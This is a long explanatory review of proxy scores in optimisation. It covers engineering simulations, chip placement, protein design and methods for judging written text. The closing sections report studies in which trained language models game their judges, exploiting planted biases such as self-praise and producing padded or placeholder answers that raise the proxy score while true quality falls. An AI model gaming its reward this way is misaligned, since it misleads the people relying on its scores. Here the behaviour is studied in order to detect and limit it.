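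The errors that Starostina and colleagues found are less dramatic but more typical of engineering work. Tosca comes with an example in which it reshapes a hole in a metal plate to reduce the peak stress. The example's mesh has only 16 elements along the edge of the modeled quarter of the hole. Tosca's best shape had a sharp step too small for those elements to represent, so the calculated peak stress was 95.5 MPa, compared with 109.4 MPa on a mesh with 96 elements. The shape was still much better than the original hole, but the coarse mesh understated its peak stress by about 13%.

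The stent simulation had a similar weakness in its material data. The measurements stopped at a strain of 0.18, and the model held the stress constant beyond that. When Tosca started from the original stent, the stress it was minimizing fell by 39%, while strain built up in areas that its score did not cover. One element reached a strain of 0.47. Even if the score had covered those areas, a score based on stress could not have detected the excess strain, because stress in the model did not rise once strain passed 0.18.

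The supports also caused a problem, because fixing three points to keep the stent from sliding away in the simulation adds artificial strain to the six nearest crowns. When Starostina and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the numbers without telling it that the part was a stent, it moved a connecting strut away from one of these crowns. Q did not improve, and the stent shortened by 66% more.

Some loopholes come from the objective, so even a perfect simulator would not remove them. If the limit on shortening were a percentage of the stent's length, a longer stent could meet it while shortening by the same amount. In BesiegeField, a machine could move a boulder a long way by carrying it, so the reward for throwing also depends on how high the boulder goes and includes a penalty for carrying or rolling it.

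Each of these problems has a partial remedy:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The mesh is too coarse to show a stress peak | Score the final design on a finer mesh |
| The strain goes beyond the material data | Count the elements beyond the data, and score strain as well as stress |
| The supports distort nearby results | Recalculate the score without the affected area |
| A percentage limit rewards a longer part | Use an absolute limit |
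| Failed simulations cost nothing | Count each one against the budget |
| The best score is partly luck | Build, mesh and simulate the chosen design again |

The last problem arises even if nobody exploits anything. When scores contain random error, the best score is probably partly due to luck. Starostina and colleagues rebuilt four of their designs, and all four scored slightly worse the second time.

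These remedies work only for weaknesses that somebody has thought of. A more accurate simulation or a physical test can reveal others, as the full stent model did, but it takes more resources, so engineers usually save it for a few finished designs.

### The dispute over Google's chip placement

Chip designers also use a quick score during the search and a slow one at the end. Part of their work is deciding where to place a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory. They judge layouts by the finished chip's speed, power use and area, but design software can take many hours to calculate these for a single layout.

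In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a reinforcement learning method for chip layout in *Nature*. Its reward was a quick substitute for a full evaluation of each layout, combining estimated total wire length with penalties for crowded wiring and crowded components. They reported that the method produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on the main measures.

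Critics objected to both the substitute score and the comparison. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public designs. They compared it with simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and becomes less likely over time to keep those that make the layout worse. Simulated annealing usually got better scores, and a commercial tool usually produced better final layouts. They also found that the substitute score poorly predicted the final speed and power use, which would mean that a program could improve its reward without improving the chip.

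Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the program on other chips, a step central to the *Nature* paper, and had used much less computing power. Because of these differences, the 2023 tests can't show how well the full method works. But the main results in the *Nature* paper came from Google's own unreleased chip designs, so outsiders couldn't check them.

*Nature* reviewed the paper, did not retract it, and published an addendum in September 2024 with more detail about the method. Google now calls the method AlphaChip and says it has used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPU chips. That is good evidence that the layouts are usable, but it doesn't show that they are better than what a strong conventional tool could produce in the same time. The dispute is unsettled, although Zoccheddu and colleagues cited the *Nature* paper in January 2026 as a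 notable success of reinforcement learning.

### Proteins and the laboratory

For some designs, no simulator is accurate enough to replace physical tests. In 2025, OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warned that computer-only tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether better scores lead to more useful proteins. A laboratory can make a protein and measure what it does.

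In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported such a test. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and chose which candidates to test. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives the number for each target:

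| Target | Proteins that attached |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

The other 287 candidates had also passed the computer screening, so the screening alone would have been wrong about most of them. More than half of the successes were for one target, which suggests the overall success rate is a poor guide to how the method would do on a new target.

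凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The figures come from separate experiments, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the targets were. In a computer test of fitting a protein around a required structure, OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded in 43.7% of cases and RFdiffusion in 27.8%. Nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory.

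Onava also tested redesigned antibodies, which succeeded much more often. GPT-6.2 rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that grip the target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) attached. This task was easier because the originals already worked and GPT-6.2 had to change only part of each one.

A laboratory test can still measure the wrong thing. A drug must attach to its target, but it must also not interfere with other proteins, remain stable, have the intended effect and be safe, and each of those requires further tests.

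## Scoring the quality of text

A laboratory can at least measure whether a protein attaches to its target, but no instrument measures whether an essay is good, because that depends on its purpose and its readers. An explanation of vaccines that suits a ten-year-old is too basic for an immunologist. Two people who count the same finished Go board get the same score, but two competent editors may disagree about which of two drafts is better, even when the purpose and audience are clear.

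A text can also fail as a whole when every sentence in it is fine:

> The museum opens at ten. Children enter free on Mondays. Visitors can buy tickets at the desk. The museum does not open on Mondays.

A program might catch this contradiction, but it would have more trouble with a report that makes the same point six times or a story whose ending doesn't follow from its beginning. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of short stories in which readers had preferred one story. Some of the less popular stories were dry or confusing, and one had too many characters, but grammatical errors generally did not distinguish them from the preferred stories. Unfinished drafts are even harder to score because a slow opening may set up a good ending.

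Some properties of a text are easy to check. If a residents' group asks for a 300-word notice with two headings and the date of a meeting, a program can count the words, find the headings and compare the date with a calendar. It can't check whether the notice will persuade anyone to come. To judge qualities like that, researchers have tried several substitutes for an outcome scorer, each of which takes its standard of quality from a different source.

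### Comparing a text with a reference

The oldest substitute compares a text with one that somebody has already accepted as good. BLEU, a score designed for machine translation, counts how many of the text's words and short sequences of words also occur in the reference. Suppose the reference is "The meeting has moved to Tuesday":

| Text | Words shared | Pairs of neighbouring words shared |
|---|---|---|
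| The meeting has moved to Thursday | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| We will meet on Tuesday instead | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

The false sentence scores far higher than the true one. The problem is worse for stories because a good story may share almost no phrases with the reference.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a text by comparing it with only the most important parts of a reference text. A language model picks out the key points and the keywords for each, which make up about 15% of the reference. The score for a key point is the number of keywords in the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, divided by the number in the longer keyword list. If the reference has "boil, simmer, drain, serve" and the new text has "boil, drain, simmer", the longest shared sequence has two words and the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The language model also writes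 small programs that check properties such as length and formatting.

They used several kinds of reward to train the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and averaged its scores on five tests of open-ended answers:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 9.6 |
| Random numbers | 11.0 |
| BLEU | 23.8 |
| LLM judge with a checklist | 28.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 |

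Training on BLEU helped, but training the model to imitate the same number of reference answers helped more, giving a score of 26.7. The keyword method beat the reward model by 4 to 5 points on the two tests of following explicit instructions, the part of writing that is easiest to check, and by less than 2 points on each of the other three tests. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, so quality was measured against that model's writing.

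### Learning from pairs of texts

People often find it easier to choose between two texts than to give either one a mark. A reward model can learn from such choices. It reads one text at a time and returns a number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the numbers for two texts into a probability:

P(readers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, where a score difference of 2.3 corresponds to 400 Elo points. Training minimises −log P for the text that readers chose.

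Suppose the model gives story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so P, the predicted probability that readers choose A, is 0.69. If readers chose A, the loss is 0.37 and training moves the scores a little further apart. If they chose B, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the scores toward each other more than twice as hard. As with Elo, only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The standard of quality comes from the people who made the choices.

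Fein and colleagues used votes from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt. Votes are a rough guide to quality, so they filtered the pairs:

- Both stories needed at least 10 votes, and the totals had to differ by at least 25%.
- The story with more votes had to be the newer one, because older stories have had longer to collect votes.
- Longer stories had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

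A small reward model trained without the last step strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. With all the steps, the best reward model learned from 43,827 pairs and picked the more popular story in 78% of 2,480 new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.7% for a newer model that writes its own criteria before choosing. Its table labels this figure as agreement with commercial AI judges, but the figures it is compared with are those Fein and colleagues reported for agreement with Reddit votes.

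The result carried over only partly to AI-written stories. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed people the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. People preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. That difference is small, given that the two stories were ranked first and last out of 64, but the best LLM judge did no better than chance.

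### Language models as judges

An LLM judge does not need a set of labelled pairs. Its prompt contains a description of the task, one or two texts, and an instruction to judge them. Its standard of quality comes from its training text, the human preferences used to refine it, and the wording of the prompt.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on the Reddit stories, the highest of the judges Fein and colleagues tried, while two small open models scored 58% and 60%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges on people's written criticisms, still uses the test as one of seven benchmarks.

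Judges also have biases that have little to do with quality. Many favour longer texts, and many favour either the first or the second text in the prompt. Researchers usually correct for position bias by asking twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the results. A judge that always chose the first text would then score 50%.

Another bias is towards AI-written prose. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, give an example in which a language model preferred its own version of a scene to the original by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature. They combined five sets of comparisons into a Writing Quality Benchmark. In four sets, the judgements came from people with writing expertise, and in the fifth, from users of Chatbot Arena. They also trained a reward model on about 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had improved, teaching it to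 prefer the edited version:

| Evaluator | Human against AI text | Chatbot Arena users | Average of all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| Reward model trained on edits | 99.8% | 51.0% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o almost always chose the AI text over the human one. OpenAI's o3, a later model, did much better, so this bias may be weaker in current judges. But Pangram got every pair in that set right just by recognising the human text, without judging quality, and the reward model may have done the same. Without that set, the reward model's average falls to 67.9% and o3's to 63.5%, which cuts the reward model's lead from 10 points to about 4.

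The reward model, which was trained on professional writers' edits, predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena's users no better than chance (third column).

### Marking against a rubric

A rubric divides quality into criteria, and a judge marks each one separately. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the marks and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that add up to 1, the score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Suppose a clinic is moving and has two drafts of a letter to its patients. Letter A is stiff but correct. Letter B is clear and warm but gives the wrong date:

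| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 6 | 10 |
| Tone | 0.2 | 5 | 10 |
| Score | | 7.3 | 7.5 |

Letter B wins, although it would send patients to the wrong building. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, Letter A would win by 7.6 to 7.0. The standard of quality comes partly from whoever chose the criteria and weights, and partly from the judge that gives the marks. A weighted sum lets a strength offset a serious fault. Cui and colleagues prevented this in their engineering tasks by sorting designs into levels, and a rubric could likewise reject any letter with a false date.

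In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a rubric for Chinese greetings, such as New Year messages. It gave 30% each to language and creativity, 15% each to emotional effect and cultural fit, and 10% to richness of content. They trained one 7-billion-weight model with an LLM judge and another with a reward model. Human experts rated 92.4% of the first model's everyday greetings as excellent and 91.2% of the second's, compared with 53.8% before training. Training with the reward model worked only after the language model had learned from examples. Greetings are probably easier to judge than stories because they are short and conventional.

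The same criteria rarely suit every task. For each of 1,239 writing tasks, from legal opinions to podcast scripts, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *WritingBench*, had a language model write five criteria. A judge marks each criterion out of 10, and the score is the plain average. They tested this on 300 tasks for which trained annotators had compared two answers:

| Criteria | Agreement, GPT-4o as judge | Agreement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
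|---|---|---|
| The same for every task | 69% | 65% |
| Written by experts for each field | 40% | 59% |
| Written by a model for each task | 79% | 87% |

Both figures in the last row exceed the 73% that the best LLM judge reached on the Reddit stories, but the two tests are hard to compare. Many WritingBench tasks specify a format, a length or source material to use, which gives people and LLM judges something definite to agree on. WritingBench's annotators could also declare a tie. Wu and colleagues call full agreement with diverse users' preferences "theoretically unattainable".

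Scores can also come from small trained models. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to comment on stories. Its reward was the average of three scores for whether the comments address the biggest problem, fit the particular story and would improve it. Each score came from a small network trained on human ratings. The networks' scores correlated modestly with new human ratings of the feedback (0.43), slightly better than those of a group of LLM judges (0.38).

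### How far readers agree with each other

Disagreement among readers limits how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose 70% of readers prefer story A to story B. A judge that chooses A will agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and no judge can do better on that pair. Two randomly chosen readers will agree with each other only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for luck:

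κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers agree on 75% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

Agreement between human raters varies widely. In *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with training in writing scored AI-written texts, and the two scores for each text agreed with a kappa of 0.71. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three students compared sets of five-sentence stories, and their agreement was 0.72 on which set was more creative but −0.17 on which was better written. The second figure is imprecise because the students had only 14 prompts in common, but the researchers still replaced human ratings of quality with automatic ones.

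Readers may also agree on a total score without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked 30 Korean essays, and all three gave every language model a higher average than the students. But the gap ranged from 9 to 31 points, the readers ranked the models differently, and they agreed less about creativity and natural phrasing than about the total score.

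Agreement also depends on how different the texts are. Chakrabarty and colleagues had nine professional writers rank AI-written drafts that their reward model had scored from 1 to 10. The writers preferred the higher-scoring of two drafts 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. The average was 66%. Without a measure of how often the writers agreed with each other, it is hard to tell whether that is close to the limit for predicting an individual writer's choice or well below it.

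### Two systems trained to write fiction

Both of the following systems used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same prompt:

| | Storytelling reward model, January 2026 | POLARIS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes | Qwen-72B, with further training on stories | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Judge during training | A reward model built on Qwen2.5-32B | Gemini 3 Flash with a rubric |
| Human-written material | About 5,000 excerpts from novels | 1,388 stories from anthologies |
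| Human evaluation | 300 prompts | 60 prompt–story pairs, two readers |

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that reads a story's characters, plot so far and outline, compares two possible continuations in writing, and then names the better one. They took more than 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters and had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the better continuation in each and explain why. Gemini matched the screenwriters' choice regardless of which continuation came first for only about 1,400 pairs, and the reward model was first trained on its explanations for those. The reward model was then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct verdicts on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed. An appendix gives a different account, in which language models labelled the training pairs, so it is unclear how much the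 screenwriters shaped the reward model's judgements.

The finished reward model matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry result is far below the 78% that Fein and colleagues got from a similar method, perhaps because Fein and colleagues had roughly ten times as many human-labelled pairs. The two studies also got different results from reasoning. When Fein and colleagues trained judges to explain their choice first, accuracy fell to 72%. Those judges were trained only to imitate another model's explanations, whereas Li and colleagues went on to reward correct verdicts.

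To train the writer, the driver code picked one of its attempts at random and gave each of the others +1 if the reward model preferred it to that attempt and −1 if not. Human evaluators then compared the results:

| Opponent | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A writer trained with the Bradley-Terry model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
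| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

This is good evidence that the training improved the stories in those evaluators' judgment. The win over Gemini is less impressive because the writer had trained on this exact kind of task.

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, used a smaller writer and no trained reward model. Gemini 3 Flash marked each story against a rubric with the formula

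score = P − N + B − D

where P is the total for six strengths, such as character and pacing (up to 100), and N is the total for ten faults, such as clichés and weak dialogue (up to 151). B and D are a bonus and a penalty of up to 8 points each for anything the rubric leaves out. A story with 70 points for strengths, 25 for faults, a bonus of 3 and a penalty of 2 would score 46. Other penalties covered repetition and missing the requested length.

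Models trained towards the strengths in the rubric wrote purple prose, so the researchers added overwrought language to its list of faults. Vivid scenes and a distinctive voice are virtues, but the original rubric added up marks for them without penalising excess.

In each group of six stories, five came from the model and one was a published human story, which the same judge scored. Because the human story usually scored higher, it gave the model something better than its own attempts to learn from. Training took about 48 hours and cost under $500. A different judge, GPT-5.4, then scored stories for 180 new prompts:

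| Writer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 |
| After training without human stories in the groups | 49.7 |
| POLARIS | 52.1 |
| Published human stories | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 |

GPT-5.4 gave its own stories a higher average score than the published ones. Gemini 3 Flash also ranked GPT-5.4 above the human writers, so self-preference cannot fully explain the result. However, nobody asked human readers to compare GPT-5.4's stories with the published ones.

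Human readers confirmed part of the improvement. POLARIS won 67.5% of comparisons with the original Qwen3.5-9B, counting a tie as half a win, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. Against Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, it won 51.2%, which is effectively a draw. The two readers' overall ratings showed limited agreement (kappa 0.36), and some of the prompts asked for other kinds of writing, such as the background section of a research paper. The readers praised the voice of several pieces but noticed contradictory details and still found the language heavy, despite the penalty for overwrought language.

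### Whether good writing has a single scale

Fein and colleagues argue that people's tastes in writing converge. Creative writing courses at different universities assign many of the same books, and a classic psychology study found that expert writers largely agreed when ranking poems and prose. On this view, a model can learn taste from enough comparisons, much as a person does from "a great reading list". Chakrabarty and colleagues offer some support. They applied professional writers' edits to a paragraph one at a time, and the reward model's median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although it had seen only the first and last versions in training.

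Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found that readers judge stories by different criteria. They combined five earlier studies, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and modelled each reader's choices from 17 measurable features of the text. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading, and the other, mostly critics and writers, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and changes of mood. Lay readers in one study preferred the AI-written text in 57.6% of comparisons, while experts in another preferred it in 2.2%.

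That contrast exaggerates the effect of the readers, because the texts were different too. The lay readers compared a small model's film synopses with ones by average writers, while the experts compared chatbots' stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. The two groups of readers are better evidence of that effect, but they have the same weakness, because a feature can predict choices only if it varies in the texts people read. The reward model trained on professional edits could not predict the preferences of Chatbot Arena's users, which also suggests that preferences depend on the reader.

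If tastes do differ, averaging them can produce a target that nobody would have chosen. Suppose two equally large groups of readers compare three stories:

| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| C over A | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
| C over B | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |

Group 1 likes A best, Group 2 likes B best, and both rank C second. A Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's choices would score C about half a point above both A and B, so training on those scores would steer a writer towards texts like C. More comparisons would make the scores more precise without changing that ranking. Reddit votes could also favour many readers' second choice. Fein and colleagues noticed that winning stories there often had a twist or a clever punchline.

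The disagreement is about whether readers' judgments differ because of random error or because of taste. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats these differences as a lasting feature of creative work, which would favour separate judges for different kinds of reader. Asking the same readers to compare the same texts twice would help to settle the question, because judgments based on taste would change less often than random errors.

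Readers mostly agree when one text is much better than the other, so a single score can help to reject weak drafts. Training with GRPO also requires comparing attempts that are often close in quality, and for such pairs the professional writers preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time.

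## What happens when a model is trained hard against a learned judge

GRPO training relies on many thousands of comparisons like these. As with an unreliable Go scorer, a judge's random mistakes partly cancel out, but a model can learn to exploit mistakes that always favour the same kind of text.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

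J = Q + B + ε

Here Q is the true quality of the answer, B is bias (anything else the judge consistently rewards, such as length or a confident tone), and ε is random noise. Training raises J through whichever part is easiest to raise. Early on that is often Q, because the model makes many mistakes that are easy to fix. Later, B may be easier to raise.

### How the score can rise while quality falls

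Suppose a model answers medical questions, and a judge marks the answers out of 10. The first few warnings about side effects improve an answer, but after that they bury the advice. If k is the number of warnings, let the true quality be Q = 2 + k − k²/8, and let the judge add one undeserved point per warning, so B = k:

| Warnings | True quality, Q | Bias, B | Judge's score, J |
|---|---|---|---|
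| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 8 | 10.0 |

Quality and the judge's score both rise as the number of warnings increases to four. Going from four to six lowers quality by half a point but adds two points of bias to the judge's score, so the score still rises. Training settles at eight warnings, where the answer gets the maximum score but is no better than it was at the start.

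The proxy score is the score used in training, and the gold score is a more trusted score used to check it. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the gold score peaks. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the intended goal.

Noise can mislead training too. If 16 answers are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring answer will on average score about 1.8 points above its true score. If the noise is different each time an answer is scored, it averages out over many training steps. But a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's errors as if they were biases.

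Wang and colleagues tested this by planting biases in a judge. While training a small model, Qwen3-4B, they added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, and used the score without the bonus as the gold score. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model took 116 training steps to exploit a bonus for certain words, 301 for a particular format and 478 for praising its own answer. It exploited a feature sooner when that feature had appeared more often in good answers early in training, presumably because training on quality then reinforced the feature too.

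The damage could be large. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, training with the unmodified judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how the gold score changes as training goes on. Having people score every answer would have taken too long, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the gold judge. They trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the gold judge's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold judge.

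They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, they measured how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original model, using d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. The change in the gold score closely followed these formulas:

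- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how much the optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit fades. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in gold score under best-of-n is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1.0 at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 147 answers per question, and losing all the gain takes about 24 million. Best-of-n is therefore unlikely to go that far in practice, but reinforcement learning can, because each update starts from the model the previous one produced.

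Larger proxies and proxies trained on more pairs gave higher gold scores. Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers. In these experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping training early.

### The same pattern with rubrics

A rubric states its criteria in words, which might make it harder to exploit than a reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on questions from other sources, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers. Sonnet did not supply the training reward because it cost at least 20 times as much per token.

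On the medical questions, both scores rose until around step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's score then climbed to 72% while Sonnet's fell, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, Sonnet's score had fallen 22 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

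### Misread criteria and missing criteria

A rubric score can be too high because the judge misreads a criterion or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in scores had to come from the judges.

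Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and calculated what share all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New awards the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
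| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the new marks the model was earning were undeserved, even though the judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria. Training had pushed the model toward the cases where the judge was too generous.

The researchers sorted 53,447 of these mistakes with the help of another language model. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

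Fan and Yoon (2026) tested judges more directly in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 answers that had earned marks and used GPT-5.5 to delete the content each mark was for, leaving only general statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the marks and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The answer noted only that guidelines vary between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

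Even a judge that reads every criterion correctly cannot make up for a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions by the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers changed as follows:

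| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

A likely cause is that the rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. This explanation remains untested because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

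### How far to trust the gold judge

In all these experiments, the gold judge was another model. Gao and colleagues chose this because they were studying the relationship between two scores and could treat the larger model's preferences as the truth. But in the rubric experiments, the gold score stands in for people's judgment of quality, so the gold judge's biases matter.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge, such as being equally harsh on every answer, can't explain why the curve falls, because it would only shift the whole curve up or down. A judge that dislikes a particular style could still explain the fall, because its scores would drop as that style became more common, even if the answers were just as useful. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which is partly why they also examined the answers. Some were placeholder lists, which are plainly bad whichever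 model is judging.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that each panel member's agreement with human experts, measured by macro-F1, was between 79% and 81%, about as high as agreement between human graders on similar tasks. LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, so the panel's preference for the original model's shorter answers is more convincing than a preference for longer ones would have been. However, people did not compare the original and trained models' answers.

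### Stopping at the right time

Stopping training when the gold score peaks avoids most of the damage, but finding the peak normally requires a gold judge. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a signal that uses only the model being trained. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it.

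With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four runs, it reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show that the panel's score had peaked. The difference can show when a model has stopped learning from a rubric, but not whether the rubric is any good.

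### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit. Their method ignores a random selection of the criteria at each step. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

Suppose an answer scores 4 points above its group's average, and the method drops each criterion with probability one half. If the lead comes from a single criterion, it becomes either 4 or 0. If it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, it will usually be between 1 and 3. The average lead is 2 in both cases, but a trick that satisfies only one criterion earns a much less reliable reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation.

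These are Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. On both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given better results than dropout gave later in training. Dropout is therefore mainly useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. Dropping about 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none.

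Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria. If two criteria are duplicates, dropping each independently with a probability of one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time, and this improved the gold score further for every model size and subject. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the medical score to 27.0%, below the score from ordinary training.

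### Adding penalties as faults appear

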